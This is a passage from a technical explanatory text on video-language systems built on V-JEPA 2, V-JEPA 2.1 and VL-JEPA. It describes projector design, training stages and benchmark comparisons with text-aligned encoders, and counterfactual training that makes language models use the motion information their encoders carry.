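A language model can answer questions without a predefined list of labels. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to two language models, Alibaba's Qwen2 with 7 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and tested each combination on seven sets of questions about video. The version with Llama beat earlier systems of its size on five of the seven. All the questions were about recorded video, and the language models received only observed latents.

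### From patch latents to words

The design follows LLaVA, a family of systems that attach an image encoder to an existing language model. The encoder computes a latent for each patch of the clip. In its usual form, the projector is a network of two layers that converts each latent separately:

$$h_i = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 z_i)$$

Here *z* is the latent of patch *i*, the two *W*s are tables of weights learned in training, and σ is a simple function applied to each number between the two multiplications. With the largest encoder and Llama 3.1, the input has 1,408 numbers and the output has 4,096, the length of the list Llama uses for a piece of text. The output list *h* is a visual token. The language model uses the visual tokens and the question to write its answer one piece at a time.

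Training uses captions and pairs of questions and answers. For each example, it minimises the usual loss of a language model:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t}\log p\big(w_t \mid h_1,\dots,h_N,\, q,\, w_{<t}\big)$$

Here *q* is the question and the *w*s are the pieces of the correct answer. The loss is low when the language model gives each correct piece a high probability. The weight updates run back through the language model into the projector, which learns to produce visual tokens that make the right words more likely. (VL-JEPA, a later system, predicts the meaning of an answer as a list of numbers before writing any text.)

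This formula doesn't require the answer to depend on the visual tokens, so the language prior alone can reduce the loss. Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) found in *V-JEPA-LM* that a language model trained on captions and questions can receive information about motion without using it in its answers.

Video takes up most of the language model's input. At 384 by 384 pixels, the encoder divides the picture into a 24 by 24 grid of patches, each two frames deep, so every pair of frames produces 576 visual tokens, or 288 per frame. In the Llama run, a 32-frame clip produces 9,216 tokens, and the maximum input is 12,800. For the Qwen2 experiments, which used 128 frames, the team chose a different projector that merges several latents into each visual token.

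### Training stages and frozen parts

The run with Llama had three stages.

1. Only the projector learns, from captioned images. This stage had 16,000 steps with 128 examples each.
2. The full model learns from image captions and questions about images. At 35,000 steps of 2,048 examples, this stage processed about 72 million examples.
3. Training continues on video captions and questions about video.

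The Qwen2 experiments had an additional stage of high-quality image captions before the image questions. Scores on video questions rose most in the final stage, the only one with video, but Assran's team says still images were also crucial for good scores. They first tried turning each image into a clip of identical frames, but the model could not extract fine detail that way. They then cut images into tiles that kept the original resolution.

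The encoder was frozen in some experiments and trained with the language model in others. Assran and colleagues regard the frozen setting as the clearer test of the latents, since training on text cannot alter them. Training the encoder gives better scores, though. With the same encoder at 512 by 512 pixels, it raised the average over the seven benchmarks from 52.3 to 54.4, with the largest gain on PerceptionTest (72.0 to 77.7). The Llama run followed the recipe of PerceptionLM, an earlier Meta model whose parts are all trained after the first stage, so training on text probably changed the encoder there too.

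### Why an encoder trained without text was an unusual choice

Systems of this kind usually use a text-aligned encoder, such as CLIP, SigLIP or Meta's Perception Encoder. These encoders are trained on images paired with captions, which brings the representation of a picture of a white cup close to that of the words "a white cup". Their latents therefore already separate many things people have words for.

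V-JEPA 2's video encoder was pretrained without any language. Such an encoder might give a sliding cup and a sliding small bowl the same latent, since the difference may hardly matter for predicting the next second of video, and the projector would then be unable to tell them apart. Assran and colleagues believe they were the first to build a video question-answering system on an encoder pretrained this way, and they describe its success as "contrary to conventional wisdom". The success shows that the latents distinguish many of the things that captions distinguish. Apart from the encoder's pretraining, though, the system's training used a great deal of text.

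### What the benchmarks ask

The example questions below are invented to illustrate each type.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| PerceptionTest | Memory, abstraction, physics and semantics | After the shuffle, which cup is the coin under? |
| MVP | Physical understanding, with pairs of nearly identical clips | Does the cup fall off the table? |
| TempCompass | Changes over time, such as direction and speed | Does the cup move towards the camera or away from it? |
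| TemporalBench | Fine details of events | Does the person stir twice or three times before drinking? |
| TOMATO | Motion across several frames | Does the hand turn the cup clockwise or anticlockwise? |
| TVBench | General understanding that requires more than one frame | Does the person pour before or after stirring? |
| MVBench | General understanding, often possible from one frame | What is the person holding? |

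The same percentage is harder to reach on some benchmarks than on others. MVP asks the same question about two similar clips with opposite answers and gives credit only if both responses are right. A system that relied entirely on its language prior would give the same answer twice and score zero, while random guessing between two options would score 25%. TemporalBench pairs a correct description with each of several altered ones and gives credit for the item only if the model chooses correctly every time. A model that scores 37% on TemporalBench may therefore have gotten a much higher percentage of the individual choices right.

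All seven benchmarks provide answers to choose from, for the same reason that Epic-Kitchens has fixed labels. They measure whether the system can pick a correct statement about a clip, but not whether it would mention the cup near the table's edge when asked for an open description.

### The comparison with text-aligned encoders

To find out how much the encoder contributes, Assran's team trained four systems that differed only in their frozen encoder. All four used Qwen2 as the language model, the same 18 million training examples and the same procedure. The encoders were V-JEPA 2, two text-aligned encoders (SigLIP2 and Perception Encoder), and DINOv2, which learned from images without text.

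| Benchmark | DINOv2 | SigLIP2 | Perception Encoder | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerceptionTest | 67.1 | 72.4 | 72.3 | 72.0 |
| MVP | 22.4 | 26.2 | 26.7 | 31.1 |
| TempCompass | 62.3 | 66.8 | 67.0 | 69.2 |
| TemporalBench | 26.8 | 25.7 | 27.5 | 33.3 |
| TVBench | 47.6 | 48.7 | 51.6 | 55.9 |
| TOMATO | 32.0 | 33.2 | 34.0 | 37.0 |
| MVBench | 61.8 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 67.7 |
| Average | 45.7 | 48.1 | 49.1 | 52.3 |

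V-JEPA 2 led on every benchmark except PerceptionTest, where it trailed SigLIP2 by 0.4 points. V-JEPA 2 and Perception Encoder each supplied Qwen2 with 8,192 visual tokens per clip, so the number of tokens doesn't explain the gap between them.

This comparison does not establish that training without text is better, because V-JEPA 2 also processes the clip as a whole, whereas the three other encoders process each frame separately. Among the image encoders, the two text-aligned ones did better than DINOv2, which suggests that text helps and that V-JEPA 2 more than makes up for the lack of it by learning from video. A text-aligned video encoder would have separated the two effects, but the team included one, InternVideo2, in its classification tests and not in this comparison. The encoders also learned from different pretraining data, and no choice of language model can remove that difference.

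Another experiment supports the explanation based on video. As the team used more frames in training and testing, scores rose steadily with V-JEPA 2, which relates frames to one another, but did not improve with DINOv2, which encodes each frame separately.

All four systems started from the same language model and learned from the same questions, so the 6.6 points between DINOv2 and V-JEPA 2 must come from the encoder. These figures can't show whether the rest of the score comes from the latents or from the language prior. The MVP scores are a reason for caution about crediting the latents, because MVP gives no credit for answering from the prior. The three image encoders scored between 22.4 and 26.7 on it, about what guessing would achieve, and V-JEPA 2 was only six points above that level.

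### Encoder size and resolution

The next study varied V-JEPA 2 itself. It kept Qwen2 as the language model but trained the encoder along with it.

| Encoder parameters | Resolution in pixels | Visual tokens per clip | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 256 | 4,096 | 51.7 |
| 600 million | 256 | 4,096 | 52.0 |
| 1 billion | 256 | 4,096 | 52.3 |
| 1 billion | 384 | 9,216 | 54.0 |
| 1 billion | 512 | 8,192 | 54.4 |

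More than tripling the encoder's size raised the average score by only 0.6 points. Scores rose from 50.9 to 54.2 on TVBench, fell from 30.2 to 28.3 on TemporalBench, and changed little on MVP. Assran and colleagues conclude that larger encoders and higher resolution both help consistently. Both do consistently raise the average, but larger encoders don't improve the score on every benchmark.

Doubling the resolution from 256 to 512 pixels raised the average by 2.1 points and improved all seven scores. Some of this gain may come from the language model receiving about twice as many visual tokens. The step from 384 to 512 pixels is easier to interpret, because the average rose by 0.4 even though the number of tokens fell slightly.

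### The run with 88.5 million examples

Assran's team trained the final system on 88.5 million image and video examples to see how much the approach would improve with more data. The system combines the 1-billion-parameter encoder, at 384-pixel resolution, with Llama 3.1. The closest comparison is PerceptionLM, which uses similar data and a Llama model of the same size but a text-aligned encoder.

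| Benchmark | PerceptionLM | V-JEPA 2 with Llama | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerceptionTest (test set) | 82.7 | 84.0 | +1.3 |
| MVP | 39.7 | 44.5 | +4.8 |
| TempCompass | 72.7 | 76.9 | +4.2 |
| TemporalBench | 28.3 | 36.7 | +8.4 |
| TOMATO | 33.2 | 40.3 | +7.1 |
| TVBench | 63.5 | 60.6 | −2.9 |
| MVBench | 77.1 | 73.5 | −3.6 |

V-JEPA 2's largest leads over PerceptionLM are on TemporalBench and TOMATO, which depend heavily on motion and fine timing. It trails on MVBench, where a single frame is often enough. This pattern fits an encoder that learned from video, but TVBench is an exception, since its designers chose questions that a single frame should not answer. The two systems also differ in more than the encoder, because PerceptionLM merges neighbouring visual tokens to save space, while V-JEPA 2's system keeps them all.

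The lead on PerceptionTest is less informative than the other four because the team trained V-JEPA 2's system further on that benchmark's training set before testing it. The team did no such training for the other six benchmarks.

The Llama system scored higher than the Qwen2 system at the same resolution on every benchmark. Assran and colleagues attribute the improvement to the larger dataset, which had almost five times as many examples, but the language model, the projector and the number of frames also changed, so the data may not explain all of it. The score on MVP rose from 33.0 to 44.5, while the score on TOMATO, which has questions about how things move, rose only from 39.0 to 40.3. The additional captions and questions evidently did little to improve answers about motion.

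Even with a score of 44.5 on MVP, the model gets at least one answer wrong in more than half of the pairs. If mistakes on the two clips were independent, this score would correspond to answering about two thirds of the individual questions correctly. That is a high error rate for someone who wants to know whether a cup falls, given that the video shows whether it does.

### V-JEPA 2.1 on less data

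Mur-Labadia and colleagues repeated the exercise with V-JEPA 2.1, using its 2-billion-parameter encoder and the same Llama model. They removed 18% of the publicly available PerceptionLM data with several filters, including a separate model that judged the quality of each example, which left 72.5 million examples. They also trained a system with the older V-JEPA 2 encoder on the same data, so the effect of the encoder can be separated from that of the smaller dataset.

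| Benchmark | V-JEPA 2, 88.5 million | V-JEPA 2, 72.5 million | V-JEPA 2.1, 72.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerceptionTest | 84.0 (test set) | 80.1 (validation set) | 83.1 (validation set) |
| MVP | 44.5 | 40.9 | 43.2 |
| TempCompass | 76.9 | 74.1 | 74.0 |
| TemporalBench | 36.7 | 32.3 | 28.5 |
| TOMATO | 40.3 | 41.4 | 38.0 |
| TVBench | 60.6 | 62.6 | 62.8 |
| MVBench | 73.5 | 73.3 | 75.4 |

V-JEPA 2.1 scored higher than the published V-JEPA 2 system on TVBench and MVBench, and lower on MVP, TempCompass, TemporalBench and TOMATO. The PerceptionTest scores of 84.0 and 83.1 are not comparable because they come from different sets of questions. The server that scored answers to the test set had shut down, so Mur-Labadia's team used the validation set.

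Of the two systems trained on 72.5 million examples, however, the one with the newer encoder scored 2.3 points higher on MVP and 3.0 points higher on PerceptionTest, and about the same on TempCompass. The published system's advantage on MVP and TempCompass therefore probably reflects its training data. Scores on TemporalBench and TOMATO fell in this comparison too, by 3.8 and 3.4 points, even though the newer encoder is twice as large. Mur-Labadia and colleagues point out that both benchmarks use questions about motion in short videos.

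V-JEPA 2.1's training on visible patches is a possible cause. When the team first added this training to a smaller encoder, its accuracy on Something-Something v2 fell from 72.8% to 62.5%. Training the encoder's intermediate layers as well brought accuracy back to 72.1%. The encoder may still have been somewhat worse at capturing fine motion, but the question-answering runs do not isolate this effect. They show that an encoder that is better on average can be worse for describing how a cup moves, which a person reading a robot's plan would care about.

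### The predictor plays no part

In all these systems, the predictor has no role once pretraining ends. The encoder processes a finished clip, and the language model answers from the resulting latents. Meta announced the question-answering scores together with the action anticipation result, but the question-answering scores are evidence only of understanding. The Llama system could still answer a question about what will happen to the cup next, but its answer would be the language model's own forecast from observed latents and general knowledge. That forecast could differ from what V-JEPA 2's predictor would compute for the same moment.

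Giving the language model predicted latents sounds like a small change, because the predictor learns to imitate the encoder's output. Several details stand in the way:

- If training on text has altered the encoder, the projector has learned to convert the altered latents, while the predictor still outputs the original kind.
- V-JEPA 2-AC predicts latents of single frames at 256 pixels, but the Llama system learned from clips at 384 pixels.
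- Predicted latents contain errors and tend towards a middle outcome when several are possible. The projector never encountered such latents in training, so its output for them could be misleading even if the language model's answer is fluent.

A frozen encoder removes only the first of these problems. For future work, Assran and colleagues suggest using the alignment with a language model as a starting point for giving V-JEPA 2-AC its goals in words instead of photographs. That would turn a sentence into a latent, but inspecting a plan requires the reverse mapping, from a predicted latent to a sentence.

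Kim and colleagues note that Meta released the encoders of V-JEPA 2 and 2.1 but not the versions aligned with a language model. Outside researchers who want to feed predicted latents to the Llama system would therefore first have to rebuild it. Assran's team used 512 H100 graphics processors for the system's second and third training stages.

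## V-JEPA-LM: motion information that the language model receives but does not use

Because Meta released only the encoders, Kim and colleagues built their own question-answering systems, a family of six models called V-JEPA-LM. Each model joins a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder to a Qwen3 or Llama language model with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their preprint traces information about an object's speed from the encoder, through the projector and the language model, to the answer.

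### The speed test

Each test video shows the same clip twice, one copy above the other. Both copies have 32 frames, but the frames of one copy may cover a longer stretch of the recording, so everything in that copy moves faster. The language model has to choose whether the upper copy is faster, slower or equally fast, so guessing would score 33.3%. Kim and colleagues made three versions of each of 180 clips, for a total of 540 items. The speed ratios (1.6, 2.5 and 4.0) never occur in the training data.

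The team trained one system of about 2 billion parameters on captions and questions, and another on the same material plus "counterfactual" examples, described below. They trained linear probes at several points inside each system to recover the correct answer. The table gives accuracy after 8,000 training steps, a little under a third of the full run.

| Where the team measured | Captions and questions | With counterfactual examples |
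|---|---|---|
| Probe on the encoder's latents | 86.7% | 86.8% |
| Probe after the projector | 83.5% | 91.2% |
| Probe at the answer position | 47–54% | 96% from layer 18 on |
| The system's own answer | 33.7% | 92.8% |

The answer position is the last position in the language model's input, where the model computes the next word. In the system trained on captions and questions, the projector passes on nearly all the speed information, but much of it does not reach the answer position in a form that a linear probe can recover. The information that does arrive has no visible effect on the answers, which are at chance. Training to the end of the run did not help, and the final score was 33.3%.

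The comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on labelled speed items while the language model had never been trained on stacked clips. The unfamiliar format could explain part of the language model's failure. But the same system scored only 32.4% on the speed questions of two existing benchmarks, TOMATO and TempCompass, which use ordinary clips. In the team's own test, it gave the same answer to a clip and its re-timed copy 89% of the time. If the language model had used the speed and only confused the words "faster" and "slower", its answers would still have changed when the speed did.

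### Why training on captions allows this

The caption "a person pushes a cup across the table" is correct at any speed, and the language model can predict its words from the latents for the hand, the cup and the table alone. Most questions in such collections can also be answered from a single frame. The language model can therefore reach a low loss without using speed.

Adding captions that mention speed doesn't solve the problem. In one version of the training data, 1.6% of the examples contained words such as "faster" or "slow motion", about 21,000 examples over the first 8,000 steps. The system trained on this data still scored 36.1% on the speed test. If the fast clips mostly show running dogs and the slow ones mostly show turtles, the model can predict the word from the animal, and the latents' information about speed adds little. Kim and colleagues prove a simple version of this, showing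 that ordinary training makes the answer depend on the type of scene when the two are correlated.

Questions about direction are similarly rare. *Which Way Did It Move?* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) estimates that at most 0.91% of the examples in LLaVA-Video-178K, a widely used training dataset, depend on which way something moves.

### Separating content from change

To find out what kind of training would help, Kim and colleagues compared the latents of a clip with those of an edited copy. Let *v* be the clip and *T* an edit, such as playing it backwards, mirroring it or halving its speed. The latents of the original are *z*(*v*). The latents of the copy, put back in the original's order so that the same moments and places line up, are *z* with the subscript *T*. The team then defines

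$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(v) + z_T(v)\big), \qquad d = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(v) - z_T(v)\big)$$

The content *c* is what the two sets of latents have in common, and the change *d* is half their difference, so the original's latents are *c* + *d* and the copy's are *c* − *d*. For the cup clip played backwards, the content would include the cup, the hand and the table, and the change would include the direction the cup moves.

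A language model can learn to use the change from few examples if it looks alike in every video. The consistency measure κ (kappa) captures this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[\,y\,d\,]\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert d\rVert^2}$$

𝔼 is the average over videos, and *y* is the sign of the change, for example +1 for motion to the right and −1 for motion to the left. If the edit shifted every video's latents by the same vector, κ would be 1. A κ of 0.08 means 8% of the squared size of the change is common to all videos. Random shifts would give about 0.001 with the 840 clips the team used for this estimate.

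The team measured κ for V-JEPA 2.1 and three other encoders. SigLIP and ViCLIP are both text-aligned, but SigLIP processes frames separately, while ViCLIP combines information across them. VideoMAE learns without text, by predicting the pixels of missing patches. The last two columns give the accuracy of linear probes at telling a clip from its reversed or half-speed copy, where chance is 50%.

| Encoder | κ, reversed | κ, half speed | κ, mirrored | Probe, reversed | Probe, half speed |
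|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | no change | 0.0016 | 0.0014 | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| ViCLIP | 0.0012 | 0.042 | 0.0019 | 56.9% | 70.3% |
| VideoMAE | 0.0032 | 0.632 | 0.045 | 65.1% | 76.8% |
| V-JEPA 2.1, 300 million | 0.037 | 0.080 | 0.031 | 80.8% | 81.2% |
| V-JEPA 2.1, 1 billion | 0.039 | 0.167 | 0.074 | 79.7% | 84.7% |

Reversing a clip changes only the order of SigLIP's latents, because each latent depends on a single moment. The probe still reaches 65.3% because it can work out the direction of time by comparing latents from different moments. Reversal changes ViCLIP's latents themselves, but differently for each clip, so combining information across frames isn't enough to produce a direction of change shared across clips. V-JEPA is the only encoder of the four whose latents change in a clearly consistent way under all three edits.

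For speed, however, VideoMAE's κ is far higher than V-JEPA's. The average change over eight pairs was enough to classify every held-out VideoMAE clip correctly, while the linear probe trained on all the clips reached only 76.8% accuracy. The probe therefore missed much of the available speed information, and models that don't predict latents can also carry consistent speed information.

Kim and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why V-JEPA's latents should change consistently when a video is edited. They assume that an edited video is as good for training as the original and that all optimally trained encoders agree up to a fixed linear map. Mirroring must then apply the same linear map to every video's latents. Mirroring twice restores the original, so this map can only keep a component or flip its sign, and mirroring changes every video's latents only along the flipped components. The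 argument suits mirroring better than reversal, because reversed videos can show events that ordinary footage doesn't, such as a cup rising from the floor onto a table. It doesn't cover changes in speed, for which the team relies on the measured κ.

### Counterfactual supervision

The edits also provide training material. In one training clip, a person closes a rice cooker. Played backwards, the clip shows the person opening it. Both versions come with the question "What is the person doing in the video?" The kitchen, the person and the rice cooker are the same in both, so, as with the paired clips of MVP, neither the scene nor the language prior is enough to answer both correctly.

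To see how training on such a pair affects the language model, let *s* be its score for "closing" minus its score for "opening". As an approximation, *s* is a weighted sum of the numbers in the latents, with weights *g*. The content contributes *m* = *g*·*c* to the score of both versions. The change adds δ = *g*·*d* to the original's score and subtracts it from the reversed clip's. The score should be positive for the original and negative for the reversed clip, so the loss for the pair is

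$$L = \log\!\big(1+e^{-(\delta+m)}\big) + \log\!\big(1+e^{-(\delta-m)}\big)$$

Changing *m* has opposite effects on the two versions. For any fixed δ, the loss is lowest at *m* = 0, where the content does not influence the answer. At δ = 2, for example, the loss is 0.25 when *m* is 0 and 0.36 when *m* is 1 or −1.

This conclusion holds only if training can adjust *m* without affecting δ. Kim and colleagues give a counterexample in which the latent is a single number, with content 2 and change 1. The best weight is then about 0.45, and the content still contributes 0.91 to the score. The condition matters most for speed, because V-JEPA's speed direction overlaps considerably with the directions in which scenes differ, and its reversal and mirror directions hardly overlap with them. The team therefore also measured the result after training. On the speed test, the change accounted for 98% of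 the squared answer score when training included counterfactual examples and 2% when it did not. The share of pairs that received the same answer twice fell from 89.4% to 1.1%.

A program generates 14 kinds of counterfactual example from public videos. Some reverse or mirror a clip, or move a virtual camera across it. Others change the playback speed, join events in a different order, repeat an action or stop the video before an action is complete. The examples need no new human labels, although some reuse labels that came with the videos. The program also balances the probabilities that a text-only language model assigns to the answers, which makes it harder to answer correctly without using the video. These examples made up 6% of the training examples.

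Only 29% of the counterfactual examples have a partner from the same clip with a different answer. The speed examples have no partners, but each answer is equally common for every scene on average. To test whether partners matter, the team trained two more models on equal numbers of examples, one with partners and one without. The model trained with partners got both answers right for 96.7% of pairs from the speed test, compared with 84.4% for the other model. Balanced answers thus provide most of the benefit, and keeping partners together makes the model more consistent.

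### How much comes from the encoder

Kim and colleagues trained systems with either V-JEPA or SigLIP, each with and without the counterfactual examples, to separate the encoder's contribution from that of the training examples. Everything else stayed the same, including the number of visual tokens. For another V-JEPA system, they replaced all the counterfactual examples with questions about whether the video is playing forwards or backwards. The average in the table covers 12 benchmark scores at the end of training, while the other columns show results after 8,000 steps.

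| Encoder | Added examples | Average | Speed questions | Direction questions | Speed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | none | 58.5 | 34.0 | 39.9 | 35.0 |
| SigLIP | counterfactual | 62.1 | 45.4 | 40.0 | 34.8 |
| V-JEPA | none | 61.5 | 32.4 | 59.7 | 33.5 |
| V-JEPA | forwards or backwards | 61.2 | 33.0 | 55.7 | 31.9 |
| V-JEPA | counterfactual | 66.0 | 65.3 | 63.3 | 91.5 |

Accuracy on direction questions depends mostly on the encoder. V-JEPA leads SigLIP by about 20 points even without counterfactual examples. Accuracy on speed questions depends on both the encoder and the examples. Without the examples, V-JEPA does no better than SigLIP on speed, but adding them raises V-JEPA's score by 33 points and SigLIP's by 11. On the speed test, SigLIP is still near chance after 8,000 steps and reaches only 55.7% by the end of training, compared with 98.7% for V-JEPA. A model with 4 billion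 parameters also does much better with the examples, scoring 93.3% after 8,000 steps, compared with 35.7% without them.

The system trained on the forwards-or-backwards question answered it correctly on 95.9% of new clips but did not improve on speed. Replacing the counterfactual examples with human-annotated questions about the timing and order of events did not help much either, with speed-test accuracy at 36.1%. Learning to use one kind of change evidently does not teach a language model to use the others, so a text readout that reliably reports direction could still be insensitive to speed.

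As in Meta's comparison of encoders, SigLIP's weakness could come from its training on text or from processing frames separately. The team measured ViCLIP and VideoMAE but did not connect a language model to either. VideoMAE would have been more informative, because its high κ for speed suggests that a system using it should learn the speed test at least as easily as one using V-JEPA. The team trained each system only once, so the differences of a few points could partly be due to chance.

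At the end of training, the V-JEPA system with counterfactual examples scored 4.0 points lower on tracking objects and 3.1 points lower on locating events in time than the one without. Still, the approach needs relatively few training examples. The Llama version with 8 billion parameters averages 68.2 on the six benchmarks it shares with Meta's aligned models, which average about 63 after training on roughly 16 to 20 times as many examples.

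### Tests on new material

A system could do well on the speed test by memorising features of the generated videos. Kim and colleagues therefore assembled six test sets, with 3,294 items in total, and each set includes something absent from training. One is the speed test with its new ratios. Others use videos from a new collection, combine mirroring with reversal, or come from a simulator that the camera examples had not used. The six V-JEPA-LM models averaged between 94.5% and 96.3% over these sets, while ten other openly available video-language models scored between 43.5% and 55.5%. Those ten models had never been trained on such edits, so a fairer baseline is the V-JEPA system without counterfactual examples, which reached 64.3%.

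Two further checks make simple shortcuts unlikely. When the team replaced every frame with the middle one, which removes all motion but keeps the layout, the 2-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 95.0% to 37.9%. They also played the two copies one after the other instead of stacking them, so that the motion speeds up or slows down halfway through. V-JEPA-LM still scored between 92.5% and 99.2%, even though no training example shows speed this way.

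The models did much worse on existing benchmark questions. The team selected 1,350 items for which the correct option changes to another listed option when the video runs backwards. The 4-billion-parameter model answered both the original and the reversed version correctly for 47.7% of items, and gave the same answer to both for 27.3%. Of the other open models of that size that the team tested this way, the best answered both versions correctly for 31.9%. V-JEPA-LM's near-perfect scores on generated videos still greatly overstate how consistently it uses motion in ordinary ones.

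The six sets also reuse the question wordings and answer options of the training examples. All of these tests share the main limitation of Meta's benchmarks, which is that the language model never has to write a sentence. They are multiple choice, and the evaluation program only compares the scores of the option letters.

### Removing the speed directions

To test whether the answers depend on the speed information that the probes recover, Kim and colleagues removed part of the latents and checked which answers changed. They played 400 training clips at double speed and found the eight directions in which the latents shifted most. In the finished 2-billion-parameter model, they then subtracted each latent's component along these directions before it reached the trained part of the projector, leaving the projector and language model unchanged.

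Removing any directions can damage the system, so the team ran two comparisons. One removed 24 random directions that together account for almost the same share of the latents' squared size. The other removed the 24 directions along which content varies most between videos.

| Removed | Share of squared size | Unseen speed combinations | Speed test | TOMATO | NExT-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 98.9 | 98.7 | 50.9 | 74.0 |
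| 8 speed directions | 16.6% | 65.7 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 73.2 |
| 24 random directions | 16.2% | 97.2 | 96.7 | 49.9 | 73.2 |
| 24 main content directions | 43.6% | 84.3 | 95.0 | 44.8 | 72.4 |

The unseen combinations include accelerating clips played backwards, which then appear to slow down. Removing the speed directions lowered scores on these combinations by 33 points, while removing the random directions lowered them by less than 2. Scores on NExT-QA, which asks mostly about events and their causes, fell by the same small amount in both cases. The answers to the combination items therefore depend specifically on the eight speed directions. This is stronger evidence than the probes' correlations because it comes from intervening on the latents.

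The result is less clear for the original speed test. Removing the eight directions lowered accuracy only to 91.5%, so the language model must also get relative speed from other parts of the latents. The directions captured only 46% of the average shift on clips not used to find them, which fits this explanation. On TOMATO, removing the content directions lowered accuracy slightly more than removing the speed directions, but it also removed far more of the latents.

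The method needs only a set of latents and a known edit, so one could apply it to a predictor's output. But Kim and colleagues applied it only to observed latents, and predicted latents might represent speed along different directions.

### The same problem with other encoders

Lee and colleagues found a similar gap in LLaVA-Video-7B, which combines SigLIP, a text-aligned encoder, with a Qwen2 language model. In the simplest test, a coloured shape moves left, right, up or down against a plain background, and the model has to choose the direction. Linear probes recovered the direction with 99.8% accuracy from the encoder and 96.5% after the projector, but the model chose correctly only 27.6% of the time, where chance is 25%. Asking it to reason step by step or overlaying a coordinate grid raised this to 34.7% at best.

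Lee and colleagues' probes still averaged 95.3% at the answer position, compared with about 50% in the speed test. In LLaVA-Video, the direction reaches the position where the language model computes its answer, but the model doesn't connect it to the right option. The team calls this the direction binding gap. Its size varies between models, since the newer Qwen3-VL-4B scored 66.6% on the same shapes.

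Training on 100,000 synthetic videos of moving shapes raised LLaVA-Video's score to 99.7% on new videos of the same kind, but only to 61.0% on cut-out photographs of objects moving across real scenes. Lee and colleagues found that each direction of motion shifts the numbers at the answer position similarly in both settings, but more weakly in the real scenes. When they strengthened this shift, accuracy rose by up to 15.5 points. However, they used the correct answer to decide which shift to strengthen, so some improvement was likely whatever the cause of the errors.

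The proposed remedy, DeltaDirect, gives better support for the explanation. During training, a small additional network learns to predict the object's movement from the difference between the projector's outputs for neighbouring frames, which pushes the projector to represent movement more strongly. This network is discarded after training. Accuracy on the cut-out photographs rose from 61.0% to 72.5%. On real videos, which were not in the training data, accuracy reached 64.5%, compared with 58.6% after training on the synthetic examples alone and 43.1% for the original model.

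The projector can also be the obstacle. *Tracing the Arrow of Time* (Han, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell if a short video is playing forwards or backwards, a task on which people score 89.2%. Probes on two V-JEPA encoders reached 85.0% and 88.8%, while probes on encoders that handle frames separately stayed near 50%. One of these, DINOv2, could not have done better on this test, because reversing a clip changes only the order of its latents and the probe pools them without using their order.

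Han and colleagues used InternVideo2 rather than connecting V-JEPA to a language model. This video encoder has versions from before and after training with text. A probe on the final latents scored 81.1% before that training and 49.5% after it. The later version's middle layers still contained the information, so training with text appears to remove it, or make it harder to recover, only in the last layers.

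With the earlier version, a Q-Former projector, which uses a fixed number of learned queries to gather information from all the latents, left the language model near chance even after training on forwards-or-backwards questions. With a simpler projector that kept the moments of the video separate, the language model scored 95.1%. A text readout can therefore fail because of the projector even when the encoder and the training questions are suitable.

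Even with a good projector, the system still needed the right training questions. Han and colleagues trained a system with the simpler projector on about a million general examples, and it scored 50.7%. Adding forwards-or-backwards questions to the training data raised the score to 98.1%. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that the training questions determine which information a language model uses. The two teams' results differ on how far the benefit extends to other tests. Han and colleagues' added questions raised scores on a separate test of direction by up to 6.0 points and on TVBench by up to 1.3. In the V-JEPA experiment with the same kind of question, the TVBench score fell from 71.7 to 69.0, perhaps because the other training data already contained many questions about time.

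## VL-JEPA: predicting the meaning of an answer before writing it

The question-answering systems described so far learn to reproduce the exact words of a reference answer. If the reference is "the lamp is turned off" and a system favours "room will go dark", training penalises it, even though both answers are right. *VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that instead predicts a text embedding, a list of numbers that represents what a text means. The model turns the embedding into words only when someone wants to read them.

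### Four components

Given the cup clip and the question "What is the hand doing?", the model works as follows.

1. The video encoder, a V-JEPA 2 encoder with 304 million parameters, turns the clip into observed latents.
2. The predictor takes these latents and the question, and computes a single list of 1,536 numbers, the predicted embedding of the answer.
3. During training, a text encoder turns the correct answer, "pushing a cup across the table", into an embedding of the same length. This is the target.
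4. When someone wants text, a decoder converts the predicted embedding into a sentence.

The predictor consists of the last eight layers of a small Llama model and has 490 million parameters. In an ordinary language model, each position can use information only from earlier positions. Chen's team removed this restriction so the question can influence how the predictor processes the video. The text encoder starts out as EmbeddingGemma, a 300-million-parameter model that gives texts with similar meanings similar embeddings. The decoder is not used in the main training. The team calls it lightweight but does not describe its architecture or training.

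Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from captions alone, starting with 2 billion image examples and continuing with video. The second adds 25 million questions with answers. The conference version of *VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2026) reports a model with more video training than the preprint's. That model's first stage took four weeks on 192 H200 graphics processors.

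Both versions describe the video encoder as frozen by default. However, *Action100M* (2026), a companion paper on the video captions, lists a final round of pretraining, with 32 frames per clip, in which the encoder was unfrozen. The finished model's latents therefore probably differ from those of the original V-JEPA 2.

### A different kind of predictor

V-JEPA 2, V-JEPA 2-AC and VL-JEPA each have a component called the predictor, but the three components compute different things.

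| Model | The predictor receives | The predictor computes |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Latents of visible patches, positions of missing ones | Latents of the missing patches |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Latents so far, gripper states, arm movements | Latent of the next frame |
| VL-JEPA | Latents of a clip, a question in words | Embedding of the answer |

The "predictive" in VL-JEPA's name therefore refers to predicting text, usually about video the encoder has already processed. The system does not use V-JEPA 2's own predictor.

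A person can still ask VL-JEPA about the future, as in Chen and colleagues' example, "What will happen here if I flip this light switch down?" VL-JEPA computes the embedding of a likely answer directly from the present scene and the question, without computing a latent for the darkened room. As with the Llama system, the answer is a separate forecast, not a report of what V-JEPA 2-AC predicts. Someone also couldn't simply feed V-JEPA 2-AC's predicted latents to VL-JEPA, because those latents approximate the output of the billion-parameter encoder, and VL-JEPA was trained with the smaller one.

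### How the loss prevents collapse

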